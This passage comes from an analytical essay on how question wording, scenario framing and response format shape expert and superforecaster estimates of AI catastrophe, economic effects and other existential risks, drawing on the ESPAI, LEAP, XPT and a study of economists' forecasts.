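- Being unable to control AI sounds much like being disempowered. The wording may therefore have led respondents to think about disempowerment, which they may consider likelier than extinction.
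- Some may have thought that "AI advances" cause a catastrophe only if the technology itself is to blame, and so left out disasters that happen because people fail to manage it.

If the last reading is common, answers to the general question were too low for what AI Impacts wanted to know, and naming the cause corrected them. The ESPAI data can't distinguish these readings from a fallacy, because no respondent saw both questions. A follow-up could show respondents both and ask those who rated loss of control higher to explain why.

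The mean estimate was 1.8 points lower for the version limited to the next 100 years than for the general question (interval −0.3 to 3.9), and the share of respondents who gave at least 10% was 6 points lower. This is the order logic requires, since the risk within a century cannot exceed the total risk. Respondents seem to have expected most of the danger within a century, or to have paid little attention to the time limit.

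### One outcome or five

Within ESPAI, the five-outcome question comes closest to a test of whether asking about a single scenario inflates estimates. Its worst outcome received a mean estimate of 9%, compared with 16.6% across all three extinction questions, weighted by the number of answers to each.

AI Impacts didn't assign these formats at random. Nearly everyone answered the five-outcome question and later one of the extinction questions, so differences between groups of people can't explain the gap. The order of the questions might explain it, because respondents answered the extinction question after the rest of the survey. For nearly half of them, the survey included a summary of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that highly capable AI could be dangerous, and reading it may have raised their estimates.

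The questions also differed in content, and two of the differences should have made answers to the five-outcome question higher. Its respondents had to assume that HLMI will exist, and most people who fear extinction from AI presumably think extinction is more likely if machines can outperform humans at everything. Its "extremely bad" outcome also covers disasters short of extinction. Both differences strengthen the case that the single-outcome format raised answers.

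Another difference has the opposite effect. The extinction questions counted permanent disempowerment, while the five-outcome question mentioned only extinction as an example. Someone who imagines humanity living comfortably but no longer making its own decisions might rate that future "on balance bad", or even "on balance good". They could honestly give 3% in the five-outcome format and 20% in the extinction format.

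The gap seems to come mostly from people who gave high answers. The middle half of answers to the general extinction question spanned 19 percentage points, so at least a quarter of respondents gave 19% or more. On the five-outcome question, only about one in ten gave 25% or more to the worst outcome. Someone who gives extinction 50% when it is the only outcome listed may decide that is too much when four other outcomes have to share the remaining 50%.

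Partition dependence can reproduce the two means. In the simple formula, where w is the weight on equal shares, a belief of about 5.5% and a w of 0.24 give 16.2% with two implied categories and 9% with five. But at least half of the respondents cannot have put that much weight on equal shares, because so many answered 5% or less. The effect would therefore have to be strong in a minority and weak or absent in the rest.

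The five-outcome format may have its own biases. An equal split would give each outcome 20%, and the means for the four milder ones were 23%, 29%, 21% and 18%. These means could reflect real uncertainty about HLMI or a habit of spreading percentages evenly. A better experiment would use the extinction question's wording in both formats and randomise whether it appeared alone or with a full set of alternatives.

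### Two comparisons of arguments and examples

Respondents to another part of ESPAI considered an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up its own development. Each received one of three questions at random. One group read an argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years, and rated how likely it was to be broadly correct. The median answer was "about even chance". Another group, not shown the argument, estimated the chance that HLMI would dramatically speed up progress, "e.g. by a factor of ten". The median was 20% within two years of HLMI and 80% within thirty.

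The argument describes a sequence of causes, so the simulation heuristic would predict a high rating. But the argument's five-year limit falls between the two periods in the bare question, where an answer of 40% would be plausible. The argument is also only that the feedback loop "could" have this effect. The median only just reached "about even", since 47% of respondents chose one of the two lower categories. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that a good story raised the estimate.

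AI Impacts tested the effect of an added example more cleanly. In 2023, before asking how much society should prioritise AI safety research, it gave half of the respondents four examples of such research. The other half got the same four and a fifth, about measuring and reducing bias in AI models. The two groups' ratings differed by only 0.03 standard deviations (p = 0.56). With 1,329 answers, the experiment would probably have detected a difference of 0.15 standard deviations or more.

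This fits Sloman and colleagues' finding that typical examples leave judgments unchanged. But respondents rated a priority rather than estimating a probability, and most AI researchers already know that people study bias, so the result doesn't show that naming an unfamiliar route to catastrophe would also leave probability estimates unchanged.

### Percentages or odds

By far the largest effect of wording in this field is among members of the public. In a side study to the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a sample of college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100. Their median answer was 5% when the question asked for a percentage. In a follow-up survey, the Institute first gave participants ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United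 States (1 in 10 million). Participants then filled in the X in "1 in X". Their median answer was 1 in 15 million.

The two answers differ by a factor of 750,000. With the new format, the median participant thought humanity was less likely to end this century than a given baby was to become president. This wasn't a randomised experiment, since the second survey followed the first, but neither the order nor sampling error could plausibly explain such a large gap. The Institute changed the scale and added the examples at the same time, so it's unclear whether the scale, the examples or both caused the gap.

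Readers debated this in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. One suggested that odds alone might be enough, since people usually see percentages for things like elections and odds for things like lotteries. Another expected the rare examples to matter more, and proposed testing the two separately by giving some people rare examples in percentages and others common examples in odds.

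An employee of the Institute, writing in a personal capacity, thought the tournament's participants were probably less susceptible to the wording, because most of its experts already had views on the risks and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. A reader replied that these reasons don't show how much less susceptible they were, and that even if switching to odds reduced experts' estimates by a factor of 10,000 instead of 750,000, it would still greatly change any conclusion about AI risk.

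Katja Grace addresses the same worry about ESPAI in the FAQ, where she gives four reasons to doubt that "5%" means something much smaller:

- A respondent who believed 0.0001% and felt obliged to type a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, not 5%.
- Many respondents gave 10%, 50% or other high figures, which are hard to explain as clumsy attempts to write a tiny number.
- To her knowledge, researchers have seen the effect only once, and even if it is real, the answers in odds may not be the more reliable ones.
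- If a few examples of rare events were enough to bring the numbers down, people who have thought more about AI risk should have lower estimates. In ESPAI their median for the extinction questions was 9%, against 5% for those who had given it little thought.

Her first two reasons make a typing or rounding error unlikely, but they don't rule out that the format affected the belief itself. A college graduate who believed the chance was 1 in 15 million wouldn't have rounded it to 5%, yet the median answer in that sample was 5%. The participants may have had no stable figure in mind and picked one that seemed reasonable on the scale they were given. ESPAI respondents who have never considered the question could do the same.

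Her fourth reason is stronger, because it concerns people who have had time to form a view. But Grace and colleagues themselves point out that worrying about AI may lead people to think about it more. A researcher might also spend years thinking about AI catastrophe without comparing its probability with that of other rare events, such as being struck by lightning.

The median ESPAI respondent gave a 5% probability of "extremely bad" outcomes in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and the median member of the public gave the same figure for extinction from any cause. This may be a widely shared judgment, or 5% may be what people tend to write when they think something is unlikely but don't want to dismiss it. Asking AI researchers for odds, with a mixture of common and rare examples, would help to decide between these explanations. The public's result shows that the format can matter a great deal, but without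 that experiment we don't know how much it affects experts.

### The dispute over ESPAI's framing

Some researchers objected to the survey's questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he argues that the questions reflect an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objects that some ask respondents to assume that HLMI will be built, which not every researcher expects, and says that almost any answers to those questions could support alarming conclusions. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

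Grace replied that it is worth knowing whether most AI researchers consider the risk serious, and that at least one survey should ask, without excluding other concerns. In the FAQ she adds that the invitation didn't mention risk. Half of the respondents also rated scenarios such as misinformation, inequality and authoritarian control before they saw extinction mentioned as an example.

ESPAI's results don't fit the critics' two complaints very well. The five-outcome question includes the assumption Dietterich objects to, yet respondents gave its worst outcome a lower average probability than they gave extinction in the questions without that assumption. Van Erven wanted the question to name a mechanism, but respondents gave higher estimates in the version that named one than in the version that didn't. Specifying the route to extinction in more detail might make the question clearer but the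 estimate less accurate.

Their broader complaint, that a survey with this much about catastrophe makes catastrophe seem more likely, is harder to assess. All three extinction questions focus on the same outcome, so comparing them can't show how that focus affects the answers. Grace notes that the median is still 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. This is good evidence that the result didn't come from people already very worried about AI volunteering in large numbers. It is much weaker evidence that the questions didn't affect the answers, because questions should most influence people without settled views.

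The anonymised answers that AI Impacts has published could help, because only about half of the respondents, chosen at random, rated the list of eleven risks before answering the five-outcome question. Comparing the two halves' answers to that question would show whether considering a range of AI harms first raised or lowered the probability they gave to the worst outcome. This would be an imperfect test of focalism, since the list contains only dangers, including a catastrophe caused by an AI system with badly set goals. A list of obstacles, such as regulation and technical failure, would address the question more directly.

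## Scenario questions put to expert panels on AI

Surveys of expert panels often describe several futures instead of one. Respondents judge how likely each future is, then forecast growth, jobs or catastrophes assuming it happens. This should reduce focalism, because respondents who are asked about rapid progress also read about slower progress. But the organisers choose which futures to describe, and that choice can also influence the answers.

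### Three levels of progress by 2030

LEAP's first survey, in the summer of 2025, described three levels that AI might reach by the end of 2030. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the panel has 339 experts, who are computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in the AI industry. Soon afterwards, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues put slow, moderate and rapid scenarios to economists and other groups for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). Their slow scenario closely matches LEAP's. The table condenses their summary of their three scenarios.

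| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | AI reviews the literature as well as a capable PhD student | Autonomous laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells | AI researchers finish years of work in months or even days |
| Software | AI handles half of the freelance jobs that take an experienced person a day | AI handles almost all freelance jobs that take five days | AI surpasses all freelance software engineers |
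| Robots | Robots unload dishwashers in some homes | Robots do dishes as quickly as people, and taxis drive themselves anywhere | Robots can help in any home or factory |

LEAP told respondents that these were levels of capability, not adoption, and that a capability counted only if AI was as reliable as a human professional and cost no more. The instructions noted that regulation, social norms or slow integration might keep AI from doing everything it could. They did not mention obstacles to building AI, such as a shortage of chips or money, which matter more for a question about capability.

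The experts' average answers were 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid progress, which leaves 49% for moderate.

### The dispute over the slow scenario

In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (November 2025), Effective Altruism Forum contributor Yarrow Bouchard argued that even the question's slow scenario described something close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can, and that respondents had no way to choose a future with less progress. They might treat the slowest option as the least a sensible person could expect and adjust upwards from there, which psychologists call anchoring. Bouchard would have made the lowest option a world in which AI stagnated or improved only modestly.

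Bouchard argued that the slow scenario was ambitious because users of the forecasting site Metaculus didn't expect household robots that could do various chores until mid-2032. The comparison is loose, because the robots in the slow scenario work slowly, in a consistent environment and with occasional human help. The software part of the scenario looks less ambitious now than it did in 2025. By May 2026 an Anthropic model succeeded 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person about three hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

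Connacher Murphy, an author of the LEAP report, replied that the question asked for the "best matching" scenario, so a world with less progress than the slow scenario would still count as slow. Some respondents thought AI had already reached the slow level, so a lower option would have looked odd to them. Murphy added that more scenarios would have lengthened an already long survey and lowered the quality of answers. He also said that LEAP was a "portfolio of questions", some of which covered a wider range of outcomes.

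The "best matching" rule makes the three options cover every outcome, but respondents may still overlook outcomes that the options don't describe. Suppose an economist thinks AI has a 20% chance of stagnating and a 20% chance of reaching roughly the slow level. The economist should put 40% on the slow scenario. But that scenario describes a capable assistant, which doesn't bring stagnation to mind, so the economist might put only 25% there and spread the other 15 points over moderate and rapid progress. Similarly, an engineer who expects AI to go far beyond the rapid scenario could put too little weight on that scenario. The list of options could therefore have raised or lowered the weight on rapid progress.

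Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a grant to the Institute, thought a large effect was implausible because it would also have distorted the answers to LEAP's other questions or left a visible mismatch between them and the scenario question. He also noted that respondents gave the slow scenario only 28%, so most of them didn't seem to regard it as a high bar. Bouchard answered that if they had given it 95%, someone could equally have said that respondents had seen through the framing. Bouchard is right that asking only one version of a question can't show how much its wording mattered.

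Tereick's comparison with other questions is still useful. In LEAP's Technological Richter Scale question, respondents spread 100% over levels of AI impact by 2040, and the scale includes much smaller effects. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. In spring 2026 the experts put an average of 35% on level 8, 24% on level 9 and 11% on level 10, which is the level of the rise of humans. They evidently expect large effects even without being shown the three scenarios. However, this question is about impact by 2040 instead of capability by 2030, and the scale illustrates its levels with famous successes, which may also influence the answers.

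Murphy also wrote that LEAP was running framing tests and would share the results. The Forecasting Research Institute's reports on the eighth and ninth waves, from spring 2026, don't include any results from such tests.

### Votes reported as probabilities

The scenario question had another problem, which affects how to read the 23%. LEAP had asked what percentage of its panellists would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030, not how likely each scenario was, but the report presented the answers as the experts' probabilities. Bouchard noticed the discrepancy, and a forum user called titotal set out the objection in detail and persuaded the Institute.

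To see why the two figures differ, suppose an expert thinks that rapid progress has a probability p. If it happens, a share a of the panel will call it rapid. If it doesn't happen, a smaller share b will call it rapid anyway, because people disagree about what they have seen. The vote share that the expert should expect is

p × a + (1 − p) × b

If an expert gives rapid progress a 10% chance (p), and a is 80% and b is 10%, the expected share is 8% + 9% = 17%. The expert's answer is correct, but anyone who reads 17% as the probability of rapid progress will take the expert's estimate to be nearly twice what it is. If the expert instead gives rapid progress a 90% chance, with a and b unchanged, the expected share is 73%, and the same misreading makes the estimate look too low.

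Nobody can work out the experts' real probabilities of rapid progress without knowing what share of panellists they expected to recognise it if it happened, and what share they expected to report it wrongly if it did not. If they expected 80% and 20%, an average vote share of 23% implies an average probability of 5%. If they expected 60% and 5%, it implies 33%. Reporting the vote share as a probability could therefore have overstated or understated the experts' real estimate.

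Some respondents may not have answered the question as LEAP worded it. One forecaster said in the forum discussion that he took it to mean the chance that a scenario would win the most votes. Others may have given their own probability of each scenario, in which case the original report described their answers correctly.

Murphy defended the use of votes because they let LEAP reward accurate answers. People in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid, but nobody will dispute how the panel voted. In December 2025 the Institute corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The new wording is accurate, but it no longer gives the probability that experts assign to rapid progress.

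LEAP used a better form for a question about AGI in its eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It asked for the probability that more than half of the panellists would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The outcome still depends on a vote, but experts answer with a probability. The median expert said 80%, and gave 2050 as the median year if it happens.

Readers can still misread these figures. A heading in the Forecasting Research Institute's report gives 2050 as the median forecast, and only the text below it mentions the assumption. For one person who gave both median answers, the unconditional chance of agreement by 2050 would be 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. It would reach 50% when the conditional chance reached 62.5%, between 2050 and 2065. Leaving out the condition therefore makes the date several years too early, even if the experts made no error.

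### Economic forecasts inside the scenarios

Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in companies or policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. On average, the economists gave slow AI progress a 38.6% probability, moderate progress 47.4% and rapid progress 14.0%. Everyone forecast economic outcomes first all things considered, then assuming each scenario had come true.

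In the rapid scenario, the median expert expected the American economy to grow by about 4% a year in the late 2040s, compared with 2.4% a year in the five years to 2025. The median forecast was 3.5% among economists and 5.3% among those working on AI. The median expert also expected the labour force participation rate, the share of adults who work or look for work, to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050.

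These are modest figures for a world in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. None of the groups' medians came near the growth of around 30% a year that some economists have discussed. The median economist expected unemployment of 6% in 2050 under rapid progress, only one percentage point higher than in the overall forecast. Assuming rapid progress also made no statistically detectable difference to how the economists ranked occupations by expected job growth to 2030.

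The survey's design probably helped keep the forecasts down. As in LEAP, the organisers told respondents that the scenarios described capabilities and that regulation, social norms or integration problems could delay their use. These obstacles didn't affect the answer to LEAP's question, but they do affect economic growth, so here the instruction was a reminder of reasons growth might be slower. Respondents also saw historical data for each outcome, spent about eight hours on the survey, and wrote explanations that could win $500 prizes.

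The economists' explanations mention many factors that would hold growth down. The most common reason they gave for expecting modest growth was that new technologies spread slowly, as electricity, cars and personal computers did. They also cited trade wars, climate change, an ageing population, falling immigration, and shortages of energy, chips and data centres. One economist wrote, "Power plants and robots need to be built first." In the rapid-progress scenario, some added that social unrest or a loss of control over AI might reduce growth.

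Policy is harder to take into account, because the scenarios specify what AI can do but leave each expert to guess how governments will respond. Many respondents thought rapid progress would make large policy changes, such as a universal basic income, more likely in the long run. A forecast of participation in the rapid scenario should include the effects of such changes, so two experts who agree about the technology could still give different forecasts because they expect different laws.

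A conditional forecast also includes changes that AI doesn't cause. Economists expected labour force participation to fall to 59.2% by 2050 even under slow progress, largely because the population is ageing. Karger and colleagues therefore attribute to AI only the gap between the scenarios, which is 4.2 points (about 10 million workers) of the 7-point fall. Attributing the whole fall to AI would overstate its effect by two-thirds.

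The forecasts may even be too low. Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents could have relied too heavily on the historical data, which the survey displayed prominently. The data would then have acted as an anchor, as Bouchard feared the slow scenario did, but would have pulled forecasts towards the past. The study had no group that answered without the charts or the instruction on adoption, so it is unknown how much either affected the results.

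### Catastrophe under slow and rapid progress

LEAP asked about catastrophes in its ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines an AI-related catastrophe as one that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. These are the median experts' probabilities:

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress by 2030 | Rapid progress by 2030 |
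|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In their written reasons, both optimists and pessimists said that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before that point. On another question, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI release on safety grounds by 2030.

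The fivefold difference by 2100 is still surprising, because the scenarios describe AI only up to 2030. Slow progress until then could be followed by rapid progress in the 2030s or 2040s. In the previous wave, the median expert gave AGI an 80% chance before 2100, so most of the panel seems to expect very capable AI this century even if progress is slow over the next few years. Slow progress would then postpone much of the danger. The extra time to prepare might account for the whole gap. But some experts may also have pictured harmless AI assistants and forgotten that AI wouldn't stay that way for seventy years. In that case, focalism would have lowered the estimate for the slow scenario without inflating the estimate for the rapid one.

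Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, or about 27% a year. The median expert forecast losses of $46 billion in 2031 under slow AI progress and $70 billion under rapid progress, or annual growth of about 14% and 22% from 2025. Even under rapid progress, the experts expected losses to grow more slowly than they recently had. Recent growth may not continue, but the scenarios don't appear to have inflated these estimates.

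Panels that judge many risks one at a time can give higher figures. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, in which participants answer, see the group's answers and answer again. On current trajectories, the experts gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. If those 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. If the same disaster could count under all 18, the total could be as low as 10%. Without an estimate of the overall chance of catastrophe, we can't tell whether these experts' answers were subadditive, like those of the physicians who judged one outcome each.

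The same experts also considered a future with pragmatic mitigations, in which only five risks remained above 10%. That drop doesn't measure how inflated their first answers were, because the experts were assuming that the mitigations would happen. A reminder about mitigations would only have prompted them to consider whether they were likely to happen.

### A test using total probability

Asking for forecasts within scenarios allows a coherence test that a single question doesn't. The law of total probability, used to combine the conditional forecasts in the HLMI example, works for any set of scenarios that don't overlap and together cover every possibility. It also applies to averages of quantities such as growth.

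The economists' study contains everything needed for the test. The table uses the economists' median forecasts and their average scenario weights.

| Economists' forecast | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Weighted average | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual growth, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Annual growth, 2045–2049 | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| Participation, 2030 | 61.5% | 60.7% | 59.3% | 60.8% | 61.0% |
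| Participation, 2050 | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% | 57.6% | 58.3% |

The agreement is close, but Karger and colleagues encouraged it by checking each person's answers for consistency and inviting people to revise them. They report that the revisions changed the overall results little. The test is also weak for the rapid-progress scenario, which matters most. That scenario has a weight of only 14%, so raising its growth forecast by one percentage point would raise the weighted average by only 0.14 points, which rounding and the use of medians could easily hide.

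A stricter check uses the spread of each person's forecast. Someone who gives rapid progress a substantial chance and expects a wide range of outcomes from it can't also be nearly certain about the overall outcome. According to the study's appendix, 7% of the economists' forecasts of growth to 2030 and 38% of the public's failed this check. Some failures may come from the curves Karger and colleagues fitted to the answers, but the difference suggests that the public found it harder to reconcile an imagined scenario with an overall view.

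For LEAP's catastrophe forecasts, the test can only be illustrated. The published results give no figure for moderate progress and no overall figure for AI-related catastrophe. Moderate progress presumably carries a risk somewhere between the other two, so call it m and let it range from 2% to 10%. With weights of 28%, 49% and 23%, the overall probability by 2100 is

0.28 × 2% + 0.49 × m + 0.23 × 10% = 2.9% + 0.49 × m

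This gives 3.8% if m is 2% and 7.8% if m is 10%. If the same experts had given an overall figure of 15%, their answers would have been inconsistent, since an average can't exceed its largest component. An overall figure of 5% would have been consistent.

But the weights are vote shares from 2025, and the risks come from a later wave. If rapid progress had a 5% chance, and the ratio of slow to moderate progress stayed the same, the range would be 2.4% to 7.2%. LEAP repeated the scenario forecasts in February 2026, and the median expert gave 23.7% to slow progress, 50.2% to moderate and 20% to rapid. Scaling those medians up from a total of 93.9% to 100% gives a range of 3.7% to 8.0%. The estimate therefore depends fairly little on the weights and mostly on m, which LEAP didn't report.

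A more serious difficulty is that a panel's overall estimate can't be reliably calculated from its median answers, and even means can mislead if the experts who expect rapid progress are also the ones who fear it. Suppose one expert gives rapid progress a 40% chance and a 20% risk of catastrophe if it happens, a second gives it 10% and 2%, and neither sees any risk otherwise. Their overall probabilities of catastrophe are 8% and 0.2%, with a mean of 4.1%. Multiplying the mean chance of rapid progress (25%) by the mean risk (11%) gives 2.75%. A proper test would calculate each expert's overall probability first and then compare it with that expert's own unconditional answer.

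### Where the experts disagree

Experts who differ about AI's economic effects may disagree about how capable AI will become or about what capable AI would do to the economy. Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that the disagreement was mostly about AI's capabilities. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the variance of the forecasts, a measure of their spread, into parts.

Researchers split the variance in economists' forecasts by imagining a random draw of a scenario, weighted by its probability, then an economist, then an outcome from that economist's forecast. For growth in 2025–2029, 78.7% of the variance came from individual economists' own uncertainty within a scenario, and 4.9% came from the differences they each expected between scenarios. Disagreement among economists accounted for the rest. Nearly all of it (16.1% of the total) was about growth within a given scenario. The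 remaining 0.3% is the part that would be large if economists disagreed mainly about the pace of AI progress.

Economists disagreed about how likely rapid AI progress is. A quarter of them gave it a probability of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. This had little effect on the growth forecasts because they expected fairly similar growth in every scenario. Karger and colleagues show how different the result could have been with two invented forecasters who expect growth of 6% or 8% under rapid progress and about 2% otherwise. In that example, differences between scenarios account for 89% of the variance. If the historical charts made the real forecasts too cautious, they also made disagreement about AI progress look less important than it is.

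Economists could also have interpreted the same scenario differently. The rapid scenario includes both office work and robotics, and respondents who departed from its description most often assumed faster progress in office work and slower progress in robotics. Others may have imagined AI far beyond the scenario's minimum. Karger and colleagues count the resulting differences as disagreement about economics, though they think the effect is small.

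LEAP's February 2026 wave fits their conclusion. The median economist in LEAP put the probability of rapid progress at 20%, twice the figure in the economists' study, but the two studies' growth forecasts for 2025–2029 assuming rapid progress were 3.0% and 3.3%. Opinions about how likely a scenario is can therefore change a good deal while opinions about its consequences stay much the same. The two samples differed in composition and timing, so this comparison can't show whether anything in the questionnaires caused the change.

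If experts disagree mostly about what follows from a scenario, neglecting countervailing factors could have a large effect on their forecasts. Economists who share a view of the technology differ about how fast firms will adopt it, whether new jobs will replace old ones and how institutions will react, and a narrow question might lead them to overlook these considerations. But the size of the disagreement does not show how much the forecasts are inflated, if at all. If a question led every economist to overstate growth by one percentage point in every scenario and overall, the variance would be the same and the forecasts would still pass the total-probability test.

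An error shared by the whole panel would show up only if a random half of the experts answered a differently worded question. LEAP is large enough to make this experiment useful. In February 2026, 231 experts answered the scenario question, and the middle half gave rapid progress a probability between 10% and 30%. If half of such a panel saw an extra option in which AI stagnates, the experiment would probably detect a change of five or six points in the average probability of rapid progress. An effect on the 2% and 10% catastrophe estimates would be harder to detect, because a few very high answers can move the average more than the wording does.

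## Disagreement between superforecasters and AI experts

AI experts spend far more time thinking about AI scenarios than superforecasters do. If thinking about a scenario inflates estimates of it, experts should give higher estimates than superforecasters, and in the XPT they did. But experts might also give higher estimates because they know more, or because people who already fear AI are more likely to become experts on its risks. Data from the tournament and later studies help separate these explanations.

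### The tournament and its results

The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology. Over about four months, they went through four stages, first forecasting alone and later discussing the questions in teams. Each team summarized the best arguments for high and low estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute paid bonuses for persuasive explanations. Since nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, it also rewarded participants who correctly predicted one another's long-range answers.

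On AI, the Institute asked about catastrophe, defined as it later was in LEAP, and about extinction, meaning fewer than 5,000 survivors. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up these forecasts with the Institute, gives the medians for 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI specialists:

| AI causes | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
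| Catastrophe | AI specialists | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI specialists | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The specialists' estimate of extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. Yet when the Institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. Both may have thought that AI risk was underfunded, but we would also see this pattern if the groups differed partly in how they use very small percentages.

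Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. This seems to count against focalism, because the discussions exposed experts to many countervailing factors. The team summaries listed several: regulation might work, people would fight back, AI safety research is growing, and millions of people live in places too remote for an AI to bother with. If experts had merely forgotten these factors, reading about them should have lowered their estimates.

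However, many participants didn't engage much. Among the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. One participant recalled a team of about a dozen people, most with anonymous usernames, where feedback often took more than a week.

Some estimates did change. The Institute kept the extinction risk from pathogens out of the team discussions because it feared spreading dangerous ideas, and asked about it only in surveys before and after the tournament. Between the two surveys, each group's median estimate of the extinction risk from natural pathogens fell about tenfold. Forecasting other questions for four months apparently changed these tiny probabilities more than months of argument changed the estimates for AI.

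### Do specialists rate their own risk higher?

If focalism explains the gap, specialists in any risk should rate that risk higher than other experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute published the median forecasts for 2100 needed to check this for nuclear weapons.

| Group | Nuclear catastrophe | Nuclear extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear specialists (13) | 8% | 0.55% |
| Experts in other fields (about 45) | 8% | 0.19% |
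| General experts on existential risk (about 15) | 7.24% | 0.7% |
| Superforecasters (88) | 4% | 0.074% |
| Public (478) | 10% | 2% |

For catastrophe, the nuclear specialists' median was the same as that of experts in other fields, and for 2030 and 2050 it was slightly lower. Every kind of expert gave about twice the superforecasters' figure, so something other than specializing in nuclear weapons must have separated experts from superforecasters. The extinction forecasts fit focalism better, since the specialists' median was nearly three times that of experts in other fields. But experts on existential risk in general gave an even higher figure, and with 13 specialists, a few different answers could change the result.

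The Forecasting Research Institute also found that people who gave higher estimates for AI tended to give higher ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons. A specialist's preoccupation with one risk should raise only their estimate for that risk, so this correlation suggests a general difference in pessimism or in how people use the scale.

On biology, Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* compares specialists only with superforecasters. The specialists' median for extinction from engineered pathogens was 1%, against the superforecasters' 0.01%. For a catastrophe from engineered pathogens, the medians were 3% and 0.8%. But for a catastrophe from natural pathogens, the specialists' median was slightly lower, at 0.85% against 1%. Only seven specialists answered these questions after the tournament.

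The same specialists were less worried than superforecasters about some of the routes to disaster. Their median forecast for the number of biological attacks that would kill more than 100,000 people by 2050 was zero, for states and for other groups alike. Superforecasters expected 0.15 such attacks by states and 0.038 by others. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not be connecting their estimates of the total risk with their estimates for particular routes. If that is true of the specialists, they gave a high answer to a broad and frightening question even though their estimates for particular routes didn't support it, which is what a focusing effect would produce. Williams also suggests that the specialists may have had in mind a route the Institute hadn't asked about, such as an AI releasing a pathogen. The attack forecasts stop at 2050, while the extinction forecasts run to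 2100, and much of the danger could come in between.

### Do the causes add up to more than the total?

Participants estimated the probability of a catastrophe from each cause and, separately, from any cause. If asking about one cause inflates its estimate, the estimates for the separate causes should add up to more than the total, as the physicians' estimates for four outcomes did. The table uses the medians for 2100 that Hadshar, Williams and the Institute report. In the specialists' row, the estimate for each cause comes from the people who specialise in it.

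| Group and outcome | AI | Nuclear | Pathogens | Natural disasters such as asteroids | Sum | Total, asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, catastrophe | 2.13% | 4% | 1.8% | 0.05% | 7.98% | 9.05% |
| Specialists, catastrophe | 12% | 8% | 3.85% | not given | 23.85% | 20% |
| Superforecasters, extinction | 0.38% | 0.074% | 0.012% | 0.004% | 0.47% | 1% |
| Specialists, extinction | 3% | 0.55% | 1.01% | not given | 4.56% | 6% |

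Only the specialists' estimates for catastrophe add up to more than the total, and the excess is small. Some excess is expected because more than one catastrophe can happen before 2100. If the causes were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 22%. It would be lower if an AI disaster and a nuclear war tended to happen together. The specialists' answer of 20% is compatible with either.

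The other three sums fall short of the total. Sums of medians are unreliable, as the example of the three experts and two dangers showed, but less so when the same people give high estimates for every cause. If participants ranked in the same order on every risk, the medians would add up exactly. The Institute found a strong correlation across risks, so adding medians probably doesn't fully explain the superforecasters' shortfall on extinction, where the causes make up less than half of the total. They may have allowed for causes that nobody named, or the broad question about human extinction may have led them to give a rounder and larger answer than the narrow ones did.

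This is evidence against the kind of inflation the physicians showed. But like the total-probability test, it would not reveal an overestimate that was also present in the specialists' total.

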